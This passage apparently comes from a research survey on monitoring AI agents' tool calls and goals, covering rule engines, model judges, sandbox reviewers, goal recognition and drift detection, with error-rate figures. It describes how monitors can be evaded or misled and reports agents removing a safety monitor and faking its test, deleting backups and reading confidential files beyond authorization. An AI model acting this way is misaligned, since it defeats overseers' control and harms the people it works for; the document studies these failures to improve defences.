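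A sequence learned from one model may also be of little use against another. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) compares the shell commands in 1,135 runs of long command-line tasks. Two models working on the same task shared, on average, only 3% of their exact commands. The overlap was 18% when only the program and its script or subcommand had to match. These figures ignore order, so a rule that also required the same order would match even less often. The overall mix of programs was much more similar, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions.

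Newer models can be consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra performed the same 50 desktop tasks five times. It received the same score every time on 48 of them, and the average number of action batches per task stayed close to 5.86. But these tasks are short, and the average can stay steady even if the route taken on individual tasks changes.

None of these studies measures how often one agent repeats its order of commands over hours of open-ended work, which is what a defender needs to know. The *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* comparison is the closest in length, but it compares different models rather than repeated runs of one. The intrusion at Hugging Face, with some 17,600 actions, was thousands of times longer than Yagubyan's tasks. The findings on shorter runs suggest that a fixed sequence would work badly at that length, but nobody has measured how badly.

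### When harmless agents behave like intruders

Changing route also causes false alerts. Security teams have long taken persistence as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple script stops when a command fails, while a person tries something else. Coding agents now also try other approaches when a command fails during ordinary work.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of telemetry from June 2026, collected by the company's security software on customers' Windows machines. Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and similar agents were triggering rules written to catch attackers. Sophos sorted the alerts by the attacker's usual purpose and counted the machines affected. Among rules that block an action, 56.2% of the total involved access to stored passwords and other credentials, 28.8% involved running suspicious code, and 4.1% came from a protection that stopped agents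 from running little-known programs.

Sophos also has silent rules, which record an action without blocking it. The largest categories under these rules were evading detection (38.5%), communicating with an outside controller (34.0%) and running code (11.1%). The agents made network connections, started other programs and wrote commands in a style that attackers also use.

Some of the cases involved actions that, as The Hacker News (2026) notes, defenders have long treated as strong signs of an attack. A browser-automation add-on for Claude Code decrypted the user's stored browser data, which password thieves also do. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign, since the agent was automating a browser session. In another case, Claude listed the credentials stored in Windows. In a third, Cursor tried to place a script in the folder of programs that run when the computer starts, and Sophos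 could not establish what the script was for.

The clearest example of a changed route comes from a run in which Codex needed a Python installer. At 06:47:35 Codex tried to download it with certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also fetch files, and Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later with a different destination for the file, and about ten minutes later made several more attempts with certutil. At 06:57:47 it switched to bitsadmin, another Windows program that can download files, and the software blocked that too. Attackers favour both programs because they come with Windows and attract little attention, but Codex was using them to fetch the installer from python.org, the official site.

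Each rule worked as intended, matching a single risky action and blocking it. A further rule that ended any run that switched tools after a block would have stopped a harmless installation. Suppose 90% of harmful runs and 20% of harmless ones switch tools after a block. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, ten of them harmful, this rule would flag 9 harmful runs and 19,998 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in 2,000 would be correct. Switching tools may still be a useful signal alongside other evidence, but it can't justify ending a run by itself.

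The Sophos percentages show which rules fired. They don't include the number of machines where agents ran without triggering a rule, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents trigger rules or the false positive rate. Sophos calls the data a short first look that can't support hard conclusions, and says the shift in its customers' telemetry is not yet large.

Sophos does not recommend switching the rules off either. It has adjusted one rule, more than five years old, that was flagging the way agents format their PowerShell commands. It argues that others should keep firing, because decrypting stored passwords is risky whoever does it. An intruder could have used the same two programs in the same order as the Codex download. The evidence that this download was harmless was in the arguments of the calls, which named the official Python site.

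## What can a monitor of tool calls catch?

A tool-call monitor may be a set of rules or a second model. It can inspect a call's arguments, such as the address in the Codex download, before the call runs. It can also use the harness's information about the user's request and the earlier steps of the run.

### Following one call through the checks

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Find out why last night's sales report failed, and email the log to Dana." The agent reads the log, finds too little detail, and reruns the report with a debugging option. The new log records every setting, including the database password. The agent then proposes emailing the new log to a Dana at another company.

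A monitor could check this call in the following order:

| What the monitor checks | What it finds | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The call sends an email, so it could carry data out | Nearly everything, since most emails are harmless |
| Arguments | An outside address and a log file | Whether this Dana is a contractor or a stranger |
| Source of the arguments | The agent copied the address from a line in the log | Who wrote that line |
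| User's request | The user wants Dana to have the log | Whether the user meant this address |
| Preceding calls | The agent reran the report with debugging on | Whether the log now contains a secret |

The monitor then returns a verdict, usually to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Asking is best here because the user requested an email, but this one could give a stranger the database password.

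The tool name and arguments are in the call, so a simple rule can check them in milliseconds. The monitor needs a record of earlier results to trace where an argument came from. Judging the user's intent generally requires a language model.

### Written rules

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions and an enforcement step. In the paper's main example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement step is to ask the user. A rule can also end the run, carry out a preset action or have the agent reconsider. A similar rule for outside email addresses would catch the message to Dana.

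To test such rules, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one rule per category. They report that the rules stopped over 90% of unsafe programs. Each check took about 3 milliseconds, in runs that averaged 25 seconds. But the test was easy, because they wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks. Some rules were also too broad. Of the 333 programs the rules flagged, people who inspected the code judged 58 harmless.

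In a second experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the scenarios, and its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code in the remaining scenarios. However, a rule to protect system configuration files might cover only the files named in the examples. In a test with a household robot, o1 turned a vague request to prevent unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

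CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, describes a similar tool for coding agents called Prempti. The team behind Falco, a widely used security monitor, introduced it in May 2026. Prempti intercepts each tool call and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask. By default, it denies access to stored cloud credentials and asks about files outside the project folder. CNCF recommends starting in a mode that only logs the verdicts, so that users can adjust the rules before Prempti blocks anything.

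One of Prempti's rules blocks commands that feed downloaded text straight into a shell. The rule searches for a short list of text patterns, so, like a fixed sequence, it covers only the listed forms. Prempti also monitors only the calls that the agent declares. If an agent compiles and runs a program, Prempti can check those two commands but not what the program does to the computer.

### Learning where arguments normally come from

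An attacker can word a planted instruction in countless ways, but any account number or address in it still reaches the agent through the document that carries it. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, use this to detect planted instructions. Agent-Sentry records whether each argument came from the user's message, from a trusted source such as the user's contacts, or from an untrusted source such as incoming mail. It then checks each action in up to three stages:

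1. A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses 17 features, including the sources of the arguments and the calls that came before. Agent-Sentry allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise goes to the next stage.
2. A list holds the recipients, account numbers and similar values that appeared in earlier legitimate runs. Agent-Sentry allows a call if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
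3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request and a short excerpt of the untrusted text.

The email to Dana would probably reach the language model, because the address is new and came from a log that other people can write to. The model would have to classify the line in the log as ordinary content or a planted instruction.

A list of approved addresses can't make this distinction. In one of the test environments, a person named Lily is the right recipient for some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. If the list includes Lily's address, the attack gets through, and if it doesn't, the legitimate tasks fail.

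Sequeira and Iqbal compared Agent-Sentry with Progent, which enforces written policies. They used their own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs and a smaller set of 670 runs on hand-written tasks from two existing benchmarks. Agent-Sentry had not seen the hand-written tasks during training:

| | Own benchmark: harmless runs allowed | Own benchmark: attacks blocked | Hand-written tasks: harmless runs allowed | Hand-written tasks: attacks blocked |
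|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry | 96.4% | 96.8% | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 88.4% |

So each system allowed far more harmless work on one set than on the other. Agent-Sentry did badly on the hand-written tasks partly because the user often asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, without naming the recipient or the amount. Every important argument then comes from an untrusted file, as it would in an attack. People do make requests like this, so a company would need training runs that resemble its own users' requests.

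The paper's headline result, 95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, is less informative because Sequeira and Iqbal fitted that version of Agent-Sentry to the same runs they tested it on.

On its own benchmark, Agent-Sentry sent only 3.1% of decisions to the language model, which added about 0.07 seconds to an average run. Having the model judge every action would have added 2.4 seconds. But Agent-Sentry relies on the agent to report where its tool-call arguments came from. It checks some of these reports against the source text, though an agent under an attacker's influence might still mislead it. A forged invoice that looks exactly like a real one could also get through.

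The method is also specific to planted instructions. The agent that deleted thirty backups got the folder's name from the company's own disk, so checking where that argument came from would have given little warning.

### What Anthropic shows its judge

A model that judges every risky call can consider what the user asked for, even when nobody has planted an instruction. Anthropic built such a judge into auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode was the default by August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the earlier default asked users to approve actions one by one. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped paying close attention.

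Many calls run without review by the judge. Tools that only read or search files are exempt, and so are edits inside the project folder, because users can inspect and reverse those edits through version control. The judge reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of helper agents.

The judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own text so that the agent can't talk the judge into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. The harness also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

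Anthropic tried giving the judge other combinations of inputs. When the judge also read the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than the user would approve. When the judge read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

In the email example, the judge would receive the request, the debugging option and the outside address, but not the password in the log or the line that supplied the address. It might still block the email, because the default rules cover sending data to a destination the user never specified. Anything the agent chooses counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the judge should block the cancellation because the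 job could belong to somebody else.

The judge works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it reviews the same evidence in the second stage and reasons before deciding. The second stage reduces false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also clears some dangerous calls that the first stage caught, which raises the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

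The main agent's instructions look like the user's to a judge that watches only a helper agent, so everything the helper does appears authorized. Auto mode therefore also judges the instructions when the main agent hands them over, and reviews the helper's actions when the helper returns its results.

### What OpenAI shows its reviewer

Auto-review, the blocking monitor for Codex described earlier, checks actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists its triggers, including shell commands that request extra permissions, blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders. If the backup disk were inside the permitted folders, deleting the thirty backups would not trigger a review.

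The reviewer reads more than Anthropic's judge does. It sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the proposed action. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. In the email example, it might notice the password if the log's contents appeared in an earlier result. But it could also read an instruction that an attacker planted there.

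OpenAI does not explain why it withholds the agent's hidden reasoning from the reviewer, but Anthropic's concern about persuasion would apply here too. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer is separate from the agent because training rewards the agent for finishing tasks, so it may treat a refusal as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

### The measured error rates

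The two companies tested their judges on different data, so their figures don't show which judge is better:

| Judge | Test data | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful cases missed | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% | – | 10,000 |
| Auto mode | Real overeager actions | – | 17% | 52 |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data out | – | 5.7% | 1,000 |
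| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | At most about 0.9% | – | Not given |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | – | 9.7% | Not given |
| Auto-review | Synthetic planted instructions | – | 0.7% | Not given |
| Auto-review | Hard cases from MonitoringBench | – | 3.9% | Not given |

The 0.9% is an upper limit on wrongful denials because Trębacz and colleagues report only that the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests, and some of its denials were presumably correct. The 0.7% miss rate covers three serious types of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises the miss rate to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not very serious. The 3.9% from the MonitoringBench test is a rate per run, because one rejected action anywhere in a run counts as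 success for the monitor.

Both judges did worse on overeager actions than on data theft or the most serious planted instructions. This makes sense because sending a password to an unknown site is suspicious whatever the user asked for, while deleting a branch may be what the user wanted.

The 17% is probably the most relevant figure for everyday use, since it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. But it is based on only 52 cases, so if they are representative, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

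### How errors add up over a long run

Auto mode's false positive rate of 0.4% applies to each call, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of calls in a run, as in the earlier calculation. If the errors are independent, the judge would flag about 55% of harmless 200-call runs at least once (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), compared with 8% of 20-call runs and 98% of 1,000-call runs. To flag only 1% of harmless 200-call runs, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per call, one-eightieth of its current rate.

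The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a judge that wrongly blocks one deployment command will probably block similar ones later in the same run. If false positives cluster this way, they affect fewer runs, but the average stays at 0.8 per 200-call run. In the extreme case, the judge would wrongly block every call in 0.4% of runs and none in the rest.

A sandbox helps by reducing the number of calls that need review. In OpenAI's snapshot, auto-review denied 7 of 10,000 actions. At that rate, about 13% of 200-action runs would include at least one denial, again assuming that denials are independent.

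If every flag ended the run, auto mode would end more than half of long harmless runs, and because harmful runs are rare, nearly all the runs it ended would be harmless. Both companies instead let the agent continue after a denial, so a false positive usually only makes the agent retry. But an agent attempting something harmful can retry too. If the judge misses each harmful attempt with an independent probability of 17%, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. Both harnesses therefore limit the number of denials allowed in a run.

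### Using cheap rules to decide what to audit

Judging every call with a large model is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) reduces the cost by applying simple rules first and running the model only when a rule matches. Some rules match a single call, such as a shell command that contains certain text. Others match a pair of events, such as sensitive data entering the run and a later transfer out of the network. These pair rules resemble order constraints, but a match triggers an audit instead of a block.

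When a rule matches, the auditing model reads the task, the agent's most recent actions and its recorded reasoning. It then labels the proposed call benign, suspicious or malicious. After one malicious label or three suspicious ones, the system flags the run, blocks the call and terminates the agent.

Zhang and colleagues did not write the final rules by hand. They started with one broad rule that audited any action able to change something or send information out. Over five rounds, another model studied the errors and proposed new rules and new instructions for the auditor. The system kept a revision only if it improved this score:

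J = recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost / original token cost)

They then replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 harmful and 68 harmless:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

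The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and lowered recall by about 9 percentage points. It also halved the false positive rate to 5.9%, but this was a drop from only eight false alarms to four in 68 harmless runs. On a separate set of 74 runs, the tuned system flagged 24.2% of the harmless ones, so the 5.9% rate may not hold elsewhere.

The recall figure also includes refusals. The auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sometimes refused to examine a run because of its harmful content, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection. In one case, the refusal depended on the single word "silently" in a request to take screenshots. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 relied entirely on a refusal. Without them, recall could be as low as 55.6%. Flagging a run after a refusal is sensible when safety comes first, but a refusal doesn't show that the model recognized what the agent was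 doing.

The model caught ten harmful runs only when it audited every action. In five of them, the gate had skipped the decisive steps, which were a software upgrade, a Python call missing from the gate's keyword list, a final report and two browser clicks. The recordings identified the clicks by number, so the gate could not determine which button the agent had pressed. In the other five, the model did audit the relevant actions, but its verdicts were too mild to flag the run.

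More than half of the runs in this test were harmful. In the earlier example, where only ten of 100,000 runs were harmful, a gate with the same error rates would end about 5,900 harmless runs while stopping seven harmful ones. A gate like this could make it practical to choose runs for closer review, but its alerts are not accurate enough to end runs automatically.

### Why harmful calls get through

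In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize it to overwrite that code's history. The judge also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried changing the judge's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than good. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) offers a test for this problem in which 40 scenarios each appear in four authorization contexts, so a monitor that reacts only to the operation can't do well.

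A judge may also lack a fact that it cannot work out by reasoning. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a standard command to clean and rebuild a project. A file in the project folder determines whether the command deletes temporary build files or the source code and its history. A judge that reads only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

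Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper to fill this gap. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network turned off, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot. Of 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, 6.7% ended in harm under Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% under six existing systems, including auto mode.

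The difference was larger on 102 tasks where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Of these tasks, 7.8% ended in harm under Caper and at least 35.3% under the existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. However, restoring a snapshot can't undo anything that has left the computer, so Caper can't safely try out sending an email or making a payment.

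Some calls are harmful only in combination. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) describes an agent that reads sensitive information, forwards it outside and then erases the traces, using calls that each look harmless. In the email example, turning on debugging is routine and the user asked for the log to be sent to Dana, but together these calls leak a password. A judge given the earlier calls might detect the leak, but only if it has information about what the debugging option writes to the log.

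Other harmful actions never reach the judge. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a stress test of auto mode with 128 server administration scenarios. Auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, many of which were file edits that skip the judge by design. This rate is much higher than Anthropic's 17%, probably in part because the test used deliberately ambiguous requests and counted actions that skipped the judge.

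Coverage can be incomplete inside an AI company too. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR, a research group, examined a separate monitoring system at OpenAI. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from the company's more powerful agents was eligible for monitoring.

An agent may remove a monitor during ordinary work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent that OpenAI had asked to copy software infrastructure. The agent left out the safety monitor and replaced a test for the monitor's presence with a test for its absence. OpenAI already expected auto-review to block attempts to get around security measures, and has since given auto-review specific instructions about this kind of monitoring.

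Attackers can also deliberately mislead a judge. Trębacz and colleagues tested auto-review by having people and AI systems attack it, and found that attackers could sometimes mislead it into approving commands. They warn that auto-review does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

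## Can an agent's goal be inferred from its actions?

A judge that reviews one call at a time can miss a plan whose steps all look harmless. Goal monitoring tries to catch such plans by estimating what the agent is working toward over the whole run and comparing that with the assigned task. An agent's "goal" can mean three different things.

Suppose a company asks an agent to back up its customer table. The agent reads the table, compresses it and sends the file to an unknown server, then reports that it has made an off-site backup. The assigned goal, the task the company set, is a backup. The stated goal, what the agent writes about its purpose, is also a backup. The served goal, the outcome its actions bring about, is that a stranger holds the customer data.

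The agent may not be lying, because a planted instruction could have told it that the server was the company's new backup site. An agent's actions are mainly evidence about the goal they serve, so a monitor that infers theft from them hasn't shown that the agent intends to steal.

Some goals are also only steps toward other goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) warns that an agent may mistake one of these instrumental goals for its main goal. For example, an agent that reads paper after paper may be doing the literature review for a research project, or it may have forgotten the project. A short stretch of the run would look the same either way.

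### Weighing the possible goals

Goal recognition is the task of inferring a goal from observed actions. The usual approach starts with a list of possible goals and updates the probability of each one as the actions come in. With G for a goal and O for the observed actions, Bayes' theorem gives

P(G | O) ∝ P(O | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the probability of the goal before the run starts, and P(O | G) is the probability of seeing these actions if the agent has that goal. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

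The hard part is estimating P(O | G). Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, calculate it with a planner, a program that searches for the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They run the planner twice for each goal, once for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order and once for the cheapest plan that doesn't. The likelihood depends on the difference in cost:

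Δ = cost of reaching G with O − cost of reaching G without O

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The constant β sets how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. If the observed actions are a detour on the way to G, Δ is positive and the likelihood is below one half. If the agent would need a detour to avoid those actions, Δ is negative and the likelihood is above one half.

Suppose someone walking on a grid takes a first step up. One possible goal is straight ahead, and two others are ahead to the left and right. The step is on a shortest route to all three. But avoiding it would add two moves to the route to the goal straight ahead and none to the routes to the others. With β = 1, the likelihood of the step is 0.88 for the goal straight ahead and 0.5 for each of the others. If all three goals were equally probable at the start, the probability of the goal straight ahead rises from 33% to 47%.

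Ramírez and Geffner also tested the method on a simulated hacker who could break into servers, vandalise them or steal from them, with about 15 possible goals per case. Given a tenth of the hacker's actions, the method ranked the true goal first, or tied for first, in all 15 cases. Given half of the actions, it ranked the true goal alone in first place every time. But the simulated hacker always followed an optimal plan, and the observed actions were sampled from the whole plan rather than taken from its start, so the test doesn't show how early in an attack the method would work.

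A planner also needs a formal description of every action and its effects, which nobody has for a shell. A language model can estimate the likelihoods without that description. In an example from *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), a model was given one block-stacking move that fit every candidate goal equally well, and it correctly assigned them all the same likelihood.

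### Backup or theft?

Equal likelihoods are a serious problem for a monitor that has to raise an alert in time. Return to the agent with the customer table, and suppose that 1% of such runs serve theft and 99% serve a backup. Both goals require the agent to read and compress the table. Sending the file to an unknown server has a probability of 0.8 under theft and 0.001 under backup:

| Latest action | Probability under theft | Probability under backup | Estimated chance of theft |
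|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1% |
| Read the table | Same as backup | Same as theft | 1% |
| Compress it | Same as backup | Same as theft | 1% |
| Send it to an unknown server | 0.8 | 0.001 | 89% |

The last figure is 0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.001). The estimate is right, but it is available only at the harmful step. In the terms used earlier, D equals H, so only a monitor that blocks the call could prevent the harm. The agent's actions before that call don't distinguish the two goals, although its written reasoning might.

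The 89% also depends on the starting figure of 1%. With the earlier base rate of ten harmful runs in 100,000, the same call would raise the estimate to only about 7%.

An earlier step can help if it is much more likely under one goal than the other. Suppose the agent tests its connection to the unknown server before it reads the table, and that this test is 100 times as common in thefts as in backups. The estimated probability of theft would rise from 1% to 50% before any data moved.

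### Making goals separate sooner

How long two goals can look alike depends partly on the tools the agent has. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure this with worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd. It is the largest number of actions an agent can take, while following a shortest route to its goal, before its actions rule out every other goal:

wcd = length of the longest opening shared by shortest routes to two different goals

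One example is an airport hall with domestic gates on one side and international gates on the other. Passengers can walk four steps ahead before they have to turn toward their gates, so the wcd is 4. A barrier that makes them turn at the entrance reduces the wcd to 0, because their first step then reveals their goal. The barrier doesn't make any passenger walk farther.

The same idea applies to the customer table. Suppose a backup and a theft each take three calls (read, compress, send) and differ only in where the file goes:

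| Tools the agent has | Opening that both goals share | wcd |
|---|---|---|
| One shell tool whose commands the monitor can't read | All three calls | 3 |
| Separate tools for reading, compressing and sending | Read, compress | 2 |
| The separate tools plus a backup tool that does the whole job in one call | None | 0 |

Splitting the shell into separate tools lets the monitor see where the file is going. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers a similar case, in which the observer misses some actions and can add sensors to reveal the goal sooner. With the one-call backup tool, an efficient backup agent has no reason to read the table itself, so a monitor could raise an alert at the first read, two calls before the data leaves.

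The company could also remove the reading tool from backup agents altogether. Keren and colleagues remove actions too, but only where every goal stays as easy to reach as before. They found a removal that helped in 9% to 47% of their benchmark problems, depending on the type of problem. The company can remove more actions than this method allows, because it loses nothing by making theft harder.

### Wandering agents and unlisted goals

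These calculations assume that the agent takes a shortest route, or something close to one, which an improvising agent often doesn't. If the one-call backup tool fails, a harmless agent may read, compress and store the table itself, which takes two more calls than the shortest route. Once the monitor allows for two extra calls, the wcd goes back up to 2. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, Keren and colleagues extend the measure to agents that deviate from the shortest route by mistake or on purpose. The more deviation a monitor has to allow for, the more opening sequences of calls fit both goals.

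Dead ends also weaken the Bayesian estimate. Suppose the company's storage is unreliable, and 5% of harmless backup runs try an unfamiliar server. The probability of that call under backup rises from 0.001 to 0.05, so the estimated probability of theft after the call drops from 89% to 14%, even though the probability of the call under theft is unchanged.

In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, a lower β allows more wandering but also makes every action less informative. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, the first step on the grid would raise the probability of the goal straight ahead from 33% to only 35%. In their example of an inefficient walker heading for goal E, other goals led the ranking for most of the walk, and E came out clearly on top only after step 11.

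A different problem arises when the agent's goal isn't on the list. The probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to 1, leaving none for a goal that nobody listed. A company might list theft, sabotage and extortion, but OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a benchmark.

A longer list wouldn't fully solve this, because many goals can produce the same actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can identify a goal under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything and be able to design new settings, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and in the same way in those settings. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

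In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) tested whether goals can be inferred from actions when the list of possible goals is complete. They had Llama 3.1-8B play characters in a grid world, each motivated by wealth, safety, exploration or speed. A classifier trained on these runs, with the right answers supplied, identified the motivation 98–100% of the time. Each character also had one of nine moral outlooks, such as "lawful good", which the best classifier identified only 34% of the time. An action such as helping a stranger fits several outlooks.

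The classifier's near-perfect accuracy on motivations fell to between 59% and 64% when Starace and Soule applied it to runs by three other models. Guessing would score about 25%. A company that changes the model behind its agents could therefore lose much of its monitor's accuracy without noticing. The original test was also easy, because Starace and Soule kept only runs in which the agent acted consistently with its assigned character.

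### Checking for drift instead

A monitor can usefully check whether an agent is still working on its assigned task without identifying the agent's actual goal. Departure from the task is called goal drift, and checking for it doesn't require listing every other goal the agent might have. Valid runs can take different routes, so *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift relative to a set of valid runs instead of a single correct one.

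Researchers can measure how often agents drift by designing a setting in which competing goals require mutually exclusive actions. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) uses such a simulation, so each choice shows which goal the agent is serving. All the agents tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long run under adversarial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* found that newer agents resisted such pressure well in a stock-trading simulation. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted in the same direction. This could matter wherever one agent hands its work to another.

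An agent's actions in ordinary work don't clearly reveal its goal, so a monitor has to judge whether each action fits the task. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes AlignmentCheck, a monitor that uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal other than the one in the user's request.

Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, compared AlignmentCheck with three other monitors on 10,536 runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. One of the three used a profile, a structured summary of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools and limits. A run counted as harmful if the attacker's objective had succeeded, which the benchmark checks automatically. The false positive rates below follow from the published figures:

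| What the monitor judges the run against | Recall | Share of alerts that were true | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request (AlignmentCheck) | 91.2% | 95.9% | About 1% |
| No added context | 70.1% | 65.3% | About 11% |
| The agent's original instructions | 91.4% | 68.4% | About 13% |
| A profile of the agent's purpose and limits | 93.3% | 75.9% | About 9% |

AlignmentCheck produced far fewer false alerts at the threshold used here. Copty and colleagues put more weight on a measure that covers all thresholds, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful run higher than a random harmless one. The profile did best on that measure, at 94.9% compared with 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, so a different threshold might suit the profile better.

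These results probably make all four monitors look better than they are. About a quarter of the runs were successful attacks, and only 97 runs contained no attack. The "harmless" runs were nearly all failed attacks, so the false positive rate on ordinary work remains uncertain. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, even a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 false alerts. The monitors also read each run after it had finished, including the final answer, so the test doesn't measure how early they could raise an alert.

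In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that judge an action before it runs. They collected 2,264 steps by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Human annotators labelled 1,000 of the steps as misaligned, under instructions to accept inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful steps as long as the agent was genuinely trying to advance the task.

One of the monitors, InferAct, infers the task from the agent's actions and compares it with the user's instruction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judging model, it caught 96.0% of misaligned steps but, judging by its other scores, also flagged about 81% of aligned ones. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 70.1% of misaligned steps and flagged about 44% of aligned ones.

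Ning and colleagues' own monitor, DeAction, did much better. It quickly approves steps that clearly belong to the task. For the rest, it checks the screen for planted instructions, works out what the step would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's objective. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 76.8% of misaligned steps and flagged about 7% of aligned ones. It did worse on the agents' own mistakes than on planted instructions.

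A click or a command is often hard to interpret without its result. DeAction did worst when its record of the run contained only the actions. Adding screenshots helped, and adding short written summaries of what each action had changed helped more.

If the errors were independent, a false-alert rate of 7% per step would mean at least one false alert in about three quarters of harmless 20-step runs. When DeAction flags a step, it explains its objection and lets the agent propose another action instead of ending the run. In live tests with planted instructions, this cut the attackers' success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6%. On ordinary tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%. The checks took 7.2 seconds per step on average, about a quarter of the running time.

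### The right goal by forbidden means

A perfect estimate of the agent's goal would not have prevented it from deleting the thirty backups in the earlier example. The agent was trying to make a backup throughout, so its assigned, stated and served goals all agreed. The deletion was harmful because the company had not authorised it.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with no attacker involved. A user asks for a summary of a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. One agent reads the report and emails the summary. Another sees a mention of an upcoming board meeting, reads the confidential minutes and adds the board's budget plans to the email. Both agents serve the assigned goal, and the second may even be trying harder. An agent trying to write a good summary is quite likely to read the minutes, so doing so gives a monitor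 little reason to suspect another goal.

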